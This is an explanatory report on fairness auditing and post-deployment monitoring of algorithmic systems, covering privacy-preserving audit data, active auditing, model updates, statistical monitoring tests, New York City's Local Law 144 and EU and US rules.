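Synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real records without describing real people, gave the worst results. It understated every disparity in the real data, and records from a generator called PrivBayes always made the groups appear to be treated equally. An organisation could give an auditor such data in good faith and still hide a disparity.

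Another privacy method worked much better. Differential privacy adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. A setting called epsilon controls the amount. In the version that Zaccour and colleagues tested, the average noise in each count is 1/epsilon people:

epsilon = 0.5: about 2 people

epsilon = 0.05: about 20 people

epsilon = 0.01: about 100 people

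An error of 2 people changes a rate by half a percentage point in a group of 400, but by 10 points in a group of 20. The researchers found that noisy totals rarely misled an auditor unless the sample was small or epsilon was very low. They recommend publishing such totals routinely, but only alongside access to individual records, which give an auditor more freedom to check subgroups.

Privacy is therefore a weak reason for refusing an audit altogether, especially since pymetrics managed to share individual hiring records under strict conditions.

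### How many queries an audit needs

Auditors who can only send queries to a model may be charged for them or limited in how many they can send. Active auditing needs fewer queries because it uses earlier answers to choose the next query. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method for measuring a gap in AUC, for example when a model ranks comments by toxicity.

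The method trains two imitations of the audited model. Both must roughly match all the answers the model has given so far, but one makes the gap between groups as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible. The auditor then queries the model on the cases where the imitations disagree most. Each batch of answers further limits the imitations, so the two gaps move closer together. When the gaps are close enough, the auditor stops and reports their midpoint.

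| Task | Permitted error in the AUC gap | Queries with ordinary sampling by group | Queries with active auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hateful comments | 0.02 | 5,956 | 144 |
| Finding hateful comments | 0.05 | 452 | 80 |
| Guessing professions from biographies | 0.02 | 1,748 | 340 |
| Guessing professions from biographies | 0.05 | 212 | 148 |

The saving is about 41-fold in the first row but less than a third in the last. The first figure is uncertain because the plausible range for ordinary sampling ran from 1,268 to 7,652 queries. At the low end, the saving would be about ninefold. The researchers had deliberately made the hate-speech model very biased, whereas the biography test used GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model with a much smaller gap.

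Active auditing still requires someone to establish the right answers. Hartmann and colleagues assumed that the auditor already had about 50,000 texts, each labeled with the correct answer and the relevant group. Having people add those labels may well cost more than running 6,000 short queries. The method is more valuable when an auditor repeats the test after every update, or when each query sets off a long and expensive task.

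There is also a limit to how much any choice of queries can save. In September 2026, Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, proved a lower bound on the number of queries an auditor needs. Suppose the auditor permits an error of ε and a probability δ of exceeding it. Leaving aside a constant factor, the minimum is the larger of these two quantities:

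(1 − 2δ)/(1 − δ) × the smaller of s and 1/(2ε)

(1 − 2ε − 2δ(1 − ε)) × d

Here d measures how many different patterns of unequal treatment are possible, and s measures how many separate places a disparity could occur without affecting the answers anywhere else. If a model treats only one narrow group unfairly, the auditor can't discover this by asking about everyone else.

Suppose d is 1,000, s is 5,000 and δ is 5%. With a permitted error of 1%, the first quantity is about 47 and the second about 880. The larger one sets the minimum number of queries, so an audit needs at least about 880. With a permitted error of 0.01%, the first quantity rises to about 4,700 and becomes the minimum. Active auditing can avoid many uninformative queries, but it can't go below either quantity.

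The bound applies when an auditor wants to compare how a model treats the groups across all kinds of cases. A random sample can still estimate a single average gap between groups without that full comparison. Telling a 5% error rate from a 10% one takes the same 430 people per group cited earlier, whether the model is a simple formula or a huge neural network.

All these calculations take the answers at face value, and an audited firm may behave differently while it is under audit.

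### When an update makes an audit out of date

An audit applies to the version of the system that the auditor tested. States United's *AI and Elections* describes a system that changed while researchers were studying it. On or around 2 February 2026, Google AI began replacing some written summaries with lists of links, apparently more often for election questions than for others. Results from before and after that date therefore come from rather different products.

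Full audits can take several months, so asking a company to freeze its model until the audit ends is often impractical. Repeating the full audit after each update would also be expensive, so it helps to know which updates leave the audited result unchanged. An update changes the gap between two groups only if their rates change by different amounts, and the same is true when a model moves to a new hospital.

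If a hiring tool selects 50% of group A and 45% of group B, an update that raises both rates by 2 percentage points leaves the gap at 5 points. An update that raises group A's rate to 54% and lowers group B's to 43% widens the gap to 11 points.

A company can also run the old and new versions on the same applicants and count the decisions that change. If an update changes no more than 1% of decisions in each group, the gap between groups among those applicants can't move by more than 2 percentage points. This is an easy check after a minor update, but it gives little reassurance after a major one.

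Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, study larger changes, such as replacing a simple formula with a neural network. In their scheme, the company tells the auditor which models it might switch to. The auditor then uses labelled cases from the current model to find which of these would have the same gap in selection rates, within a small margin. The company can switch to any of those without losing the audited result.

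An earlier approach allowed an update only if the new model gave the same answers on the auditor's chosen test cases. Ajarra and Basu object that this would effectively prevent any meaningful change. Their scheme gives the company more freedom and can handle many candidate models. By their formula for finding one suitable replacement, going from 1,000 candidates to a million requires only about 58% more labelled cases. But if the set of candidates is so flexible that some model in it can fit any pattern in any number of cases, no finite sample is enough.

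They tried the scheme on COMPAS records and student data, replacing a simple model with a small neural network or a random forest (many decision trees combined). With 1,000 labelled cases, the estimated gap was off by about 2.3 percentage points for COMPAS and 0.8 for the student data.

An update may preserve the selection gap but change the model's accuracy and error rates, so the auditor has to check those separately. For example, a lottery that selected 50% of group A and 45% of group B would have the same gap as the hiring tool above, but it would be useless for choosing employees. The gap also depends on who applies, so an audit can go out of date even if the model doesn't change.

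### Monitoring as repeated testing

Monitoring is meant to catch such changes between audits. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating monitoring as a series of statistical tests, each comparing data from before release with data from after it. The paper doesn't report a trial of this method, and it covers only predictive models, not chatbots.

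A hospital can start by monitoring the model's inputs, because it can detect that its patients are older or its scans are in a different format without knowing the correct diagnoses. Such a test would probably have caught the switch from JPEG to PNG files that ruined the kidney model. But it can also flag harmless changes. With a million patients in each period, a five-week change in average age would be statistically significant but would hardly ever affect a diagnosis.

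Input tests can also miss a change in the link between symptoms and illness, for example when doctors adopt a new treatment. Detecting such a change requires correct answers to compare with the model's predictions.

A performance test should therefore include a tolerance, which is the largest drop that the hospital is willing to accept. Suppose a model was right about 92% of 2,000 patients before release, and the tolerance is 3 points. In a later month, it is right about 85% of 400 patients:

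(92 − 85 − 3) / 1.9 ≈ 2.1

The standard error, 1.9, measures how much the difference would vary by chance. A result above 1.64 raises an alarm at the usual 5% level, so the hospital should investigate. With only 100 patients, the standard error would be 3.6 and the result 1.1, so the same fall in accuracy wouldn't raise an alarm.

Overall accuracy can stay the same while the model gets worse for one group and better for another. Dolin and colleagues suggest catching this by testing whether correct and incorrect predictions have shifted between kinds of patient.

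### Late and missing answers

For many models, the correct answer is known only long after the prediction. If a model predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 90 days, staff can't fully score its predictions for three months. At 100 patients a day, they will have acted on 9,000 predictions before they have full results for the first day's patients.

The hospital could use returns within 30 days as an early substitute. Dolin and colleagues also mention billing codes and laboratory results, but warn that substitutes can be noisy or become less reliable over time. Substitutes can also be biased. For example, a commercial algorithm used health spending to represent patients' needs, and spending was a biased measure of those needs.

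When experts must determine each correct answer by hand, a monitor can choose the most informative cases for them to check. These are often uncertain cases, where errors are more common, so their raw error rate would tend to overstate the system's overall error rate. Special tests can account for this selection. A small random sample is less efficient but easier to interpret.

### Controlling false alarms

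Even a system that hasn't changed will sometimes fail a test by chance. With a 5% risk each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

12 monthly tests: 1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%

52 weekly tests: 1 − 0.95^52 ≈ 93%

A hospital that tests a system's performance for 20 groups every month should expect about 12 false alarms a year. After investigating these, staff may stop taking later alarms seriously.

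The Bonferroni correction works if the hospital knows in advance how many tests it will run, but monitoring may continue for years. A sequential test lets the hospital check the results any number of times. Suppose the hospital accepts an error rate of 8% and wants to know if the rate has doubled to 16%. As with the imaginary bets on user reports, the hospital starts with a score of 1. It then multiplies the score by 16/8 = 2 after each wrong prediction and by 84/92 ≈ 0.91 after each right one.

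If the error rate stays at 8%, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, the level that raises an alarm. If the rate is 16% from the start, the score typically reaches 20 after about 87 cases. Detection takes much longer if the model works well at first. After 1,000 cases at 8%, the score will typically have fallen below a trillionth. If the error rate then rose to 16%, the score could take about 900 more cases to reach 20.

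The CUSUM (cumulative sum) method fixes this by never letting the score fall below 1. Dolin and colleagues cite its use for tracking changes in the inputs to medical AI. CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, though, so the hospital chooses how rare false alarms should be.

| Score that raises an alarm | Average number of cases before a false alarm, at least | Typical number of cases to detect a doubled error rate |
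|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 267 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 334 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 67 cases to the delay. But for a group that makes up 1% of patients, a delay of 267 cases means waiting for about 26,700 patients. Other methods limit the share of alarms that are false when many groups and measures are monitored at once.

### How much monitoring happens?

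Dolin and colleagues report that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medical regulator, had a plan for surveillance after release. They cite *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, by Muralidharan and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, October 2024). As its title indicates, the review covered what companies had reported. Some may monitor their products without saying so, and others may have published a plan and not followed it, so 9% is a poor estimate of the share of tools that are monitored.

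Records of actual harm are no more conclusive. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* finds that, of the devices cleared up to July 2023, 5.2% had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled. Both rates are lower than for comparable devices without AI. The AI devices might be safer, or people might recognise and report their failures less often.

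The poor quality of the reports makes the second explanation hard to dismiss. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's database of adverse event reports for AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. It found a lot of missing data, and much of the rest was inaccurate, vague or misleading. The reports contained nothing about whether a model's training data represented the patients it was used on. An inspector could learn from them that a device had failed but would struggle to learn whether it failed one group more than another.

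### Independence, cost and who pays

The auditors with the best access are usually the least independent. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's own staff typically have full access, outside firms that it trusts have partial access, and academics and charities can only send queries. Verma and colleagues note that the public doesn't find internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

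A company that pays for an outside audit can choose the auditor, set the questions and decide whether to hire the same firm again. A firm that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Auditors who take no money from the company avoid this conflict, but they have to find funding elsewhere, and the company may refuse to cooperate. Zaccour and colleagues report that corporate pressure ended AlgorithmWatch's investigation of Instagram, and that the Dutch government refused to allow a technical audit of SyRI, its welfare fraud system.

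Partial cooperation can be misleading too. A company that gives auditors only a small or synthetic dataset can say it welcomed an independent audit, even if the data could never have revealed a problem. An audit report should therefore state who paid, who chose the questions, what data the auditor asked for and didn't get, and whether the company could block publication.

The company could still pay for the audit without choosing the auditor, for example by paying a fee to a regulator or another independent body that picks the auditor and agrees on the questions. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, though the auditor would still need the company's help to understand the system.

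An outside auditor can't easily monitor every decision for years, and the organisation that uses a system already has its records. It makes sense for the organisation to run the routine tests and for an outsider to check them from time to time. The outsider should be able to see the alarms that staff dismissed, and could change some of the stored records to test whether the monitor raises an alarm. The budget also has to cover people who establish the correct answers, since a hospital that wants 267 checked cases for each of 20 separate groups needs 5,340 cases in total.

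## Are feedback and audits required by law, and do the rules work?

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial software. It covers tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since 5 July 2023. It is the best-studied law of its kind, so it provides the clearest evidence of what happens when audits are mandatory.

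### What New York requires

An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer has to provide one only if another law requires it, for example to accommodate a disabled applicant. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

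The auditor compares men with women, racial and ethnic groups with one another, and combinations such as Black women and white men. If the tool picks people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios. If it gives scores, they instead use the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, criticise the required measures for not reflecting how employers use the tools.

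An audit that compares how many people in each group score above the median can miss a larger gap among the top scorers. Suppose two groups of equal size apply and the employer interviews the top 10% of applicants. If 52% of group A and 48% of group B score above the median, the audit's ratio is 0.92. But if 13% of group A and 7% of group B in the same pool reach the top 10%, the ratio for interviews is 0.54.

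Local Law 144 doesn't cover age or disability, and auditors don't have to check whether the people a tool rejected could have done the job. They may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws still apply.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two employers use the same software, only one may therefore need an audit.

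### What employers posted

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the results and emailed employers to ask what the students had missed. They found that 18 employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice to candidates, and 11 had posted both.

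The share of employers who obeyed the law is unknown, because nobody knows how many of the 391 it covered. Galdón-Clavell describes the 18 that posted an audit as 5% of "covered employers", but they are about 5% of all 391. If the law covered 30 employers, including those 18, the share of covered employers that posted an audit would be 60%, and if it covered 300, the share would be only 6%.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided its tool is exempt, or might be withholding a bad result. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

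They searched only four months after enforcement began, and most of the employers they checked hire Cornell graduates. Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications, according to an industry report. Much of that software may fall outside the law. They found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, though some employers may have stopped using the audited tool.

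### Why nearly all the ratios were above 0.8

The audits that Wright and colleagues collected contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. But Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits in the larger collection.

Much of the difference comes from counting ratios in one case and audits in the other. A full audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for combinations of the two. Even if each ratio had only a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, many audits would contain at least one:

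1 − (377/386)^23 ≈ 42%

This is a rough estimate because the ratios in an audit aren't independent, but it shows that the two findings are compatible. The share of ratios above 0.8 is also inflated, because the most-selected group in each comparison should have a ratio of 1 by definition. At least three of the 23 ratios therefore can't fall below 0.8.

Neither figure shows how common disparities are among all hiring tools, because employers choose what to post. Suppose 100 employers each commission an audit, and half of the audits contain a low ratio. If 20 of the 50 employers without a low ratio post their audits, but only one of the 50 with a low ratio does, 20 of the 21 published audits (95%) will contain no low ratio.

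Employers have a reason to be selective about which audits they publish, because a ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue or lead to a federal investigation. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not complying at $547,500 a year, which could be much less than the cost of a discrimination case. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, and that many, if not most, tools on the market had ratios below 0.8. One employer took down an audit with low ratios, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

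More than half of the audits in the larger collection contained a bad result, so employers can't be hiding all of them. But researchers can't correct for the selection without knowing how many audits are missing.

The published ratios may also be wrong. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose a tool selected 50 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and the most-selected group has a rate of 55%. The published ratio is 50/55, or 0.91. If another 100 applicants didn't state their race and all of them belong to the first group, that group's true selection rate could be from 25% (50 of 200) to 75% (150 of 200), depending on how many of them the tool selected. The ratio could then be from 0.45 to 1.36.

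Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The calculation assumes that the missing applicants all belong to one group, which is unlikely. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits included no real applicants. The law allows auditors to use test data when they have too few real records, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the results could not show how the tool treats people. Auditors may also pool records from several employers, which can hide disparities in individual jobs. An employer can post a pooled audit that includes few or none of its own decisions.

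### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the law's first two years of enforcement and called the system "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints process by calling the city's 311 helpline. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

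The department received only two complaints about hiring tools in the period under review (Hoodline, 2026). This is poor evidence that the tools work well, because applicants seldom know that software rejected them and the helpline lost most of the test calls.

The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting of results.

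This is partly because the city gave the job to an agency that was not equipped for it. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and received no new resources when the law passed.

The department replied to the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more thorough reviews of audits. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. This account comes from Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and could benefit from stricter enforcement.

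Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in 2025. The department has since gained a new commissioner, a bigger budget and a research division, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to prepare by listing their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

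### The European Union

The EU's AI Act relies more on duties that last as long as a system is in use than on yearly audits. The main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and welfare.

| Article | What it provides | Systems | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | Developers must monitor performance after release, following a written plan | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
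| 73 | Developers must report serious incidents to a national authority | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| 85 | Anyone can complain to a national authority about a suspected breach of the Act | Any that the Act covers | 2 August 2026 |

The high-risk rules were due to start for these uses in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and an agreement in May 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Galdón-Clavell. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the Commission's proposal allowed until August 2028. Article 85 isn't limited to high-risk systems, so people should already be able to complain about uses of AI that the Act bans, for example.

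Under Article 73, a developer normally must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone may have died as a result. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination can count. But a developer that never compares groups may never learn of a disparity, in which case the reporting period doesn't start. Article 72 could help if authorities insist that monitoring plans include such comparisons.

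Article 85 lets people report a problem but doesn't entitle them to compensation or a new decision. The authority must take complaints into account when it supervises the market. If applicants don't know that a system assessed them, the EU authorities may receive as few complaints as New York did.

The Act also requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that the Act encourages these organisations to involve affected groups only "where appropriate", and suggest using the delay to improve the assessments.

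Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had separate duties, including reporting serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

### The United States

Makers of medical devices must tell the FDA, usually within 30 days, when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that could do so if they happened again. These rules work best when a single event is clearly abnormal, so they are poorly suited to revealing a gap in error rates between groups. In January 2025, FDA draft guidance recommended that manufacturers test AI devices on different groups and plan to monitor them after release, but FDA guidance isn't binding.

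Several states have passed laws on AI in employment. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to notify people when they use AI in those decisions, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). Unlike New York City's law, it bans the discrimination itself. But a rejected applicant still needs evidence of discrimination, and an employer that never audits its tool is unlikely to have any. Nelson Mullins (2026) reports that Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law, also regulates automated hiring tools.

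California gives employers a reason to test their tools for bias without requiring them to publish an annual audit. Under state regulations in force since October 2025, whether an employer tested a tool for bias can count for or against the employer in a discrimination case.

The newest federal commitments for the largest AI developers are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, the White House published an accord signed by six companies. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, though later reports name SpaceX instead of xAI. The companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor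 model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

These audits may have little to do with fairness. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the accord as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, and Stan describes the auditors' job as monitoring model safety. Neither description includes performance across groups. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its own safety procedures without checking whether its chatbot gives worse medical advice in Welsh than in English.

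### Rules without settled methods

A company that wants to monitor its systems properly may not know how. In 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on monitoring AI after release, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. NIST AI 800-4, published by Rao and colleagues in March 2026, combines what the participants said with a review of 87 papers and sorts monitoring into six categories.

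| Category | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure |
| Human factors | Whether people can understand the system and get good results from it |
| Security | Whether the system resists attack and misuse |
| Compliance | Whether the system meets laws and other rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system benefits people more widely |

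Their main finding is that validated methods, best practices and even a common vocabulary are still at an early stage. Participants repeatedly asked for more guidance. Open questions include how often to monitor, who should do it and how monitoring relates to auditing. None of the six categories specifically covers differences between groups, which could fall under functionality, compliance or several others, so a company could run checks in all six and still measure only average performance.

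The findings are mostly about generative AI and come from expert opinion and published work, so they don't measure how well companies monitor their systems. Monitoring methods for simpler systems are more advanced. An employer can already calculate selection rates, and a hospital can use standard statistical tests to check whether a model's error rate has risen.

### Should audits be compulsory?

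One objection to mandatory audits is their cost, which is hardest on small organisations because auditing a single clinic takes as large a sample from each group as auditing a national hospital chain. Some employers may stop using a tool rather than pay for an audit. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs to comply with the law, though it still used them elsewhere. Dropping a tool protects applicants only if its replacement is fairer, and employers don't have to publish impact ratios for human recruiters.

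Mandatory audits can also become a formality. Local Law 144 gives employers little reason to pay for a demanding audit when a weak one also satisfies the law. The audit based on random numbers is the clearest example.

A weak audit can do more harm than no audit if people believe it. When the law took effect, one news outlet reported that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", which the law doesn't require. Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor that passed tools even when most applicants' demographic details were missing, and they found no published audit in which it had failed one. Ragnedda and Ruiu warn that an audit can also make a system with the wrong goal seem trustworthy. An auditor who checked only whether the hospital algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients would have approved it.

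The argument for legal requirements is that developers and employers often have little reason to look for these problems. NIST lists competitive pressure among the barriers to monitoring. A company that searches for disparities pays for the search and may create evidence against itself, while a rival that doesn't search avoids both the expense and the risk. Requiring every company to search removes this disadvantage for honest ones. The people affected can't easily press companies to search, because most of them never see how the system treated anyone else.

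New York's experience partly supports this argument. Despite its flaws, the law made 116 audits public, and more than half of them contained a ratio that would justify a closer look. But there is no good evidence that the law has made hiring fairer. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether it is reducing or increasing discrimination.

Many of the problems in New York come from how the city wrote and enforced its law, so they are weaker evidence against compulsory audits in general. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place in a standard format and keep the old ones. Employers would then find it harder to withdraw an embarrassing result. They could still claim that the law didn't apply to them, so the city would also need to make them declare which tools they use and how.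 False declarations and careless audits would still be possible. Researchers have caught both companies and outside auditors reporting false air pollution readings. An agency would therefore need the money and expertise to check some audits itself.

Lawmakers also have to decide what happens to an employer that publishes a bad audit result. Legal protection would encourage employers to report honestly, but it could stop rejected applicants from using the audit in court. One compromise would be to protect an employer for a limited time while it fixes the problem, and end that protection if the next audit shows the same disparity.
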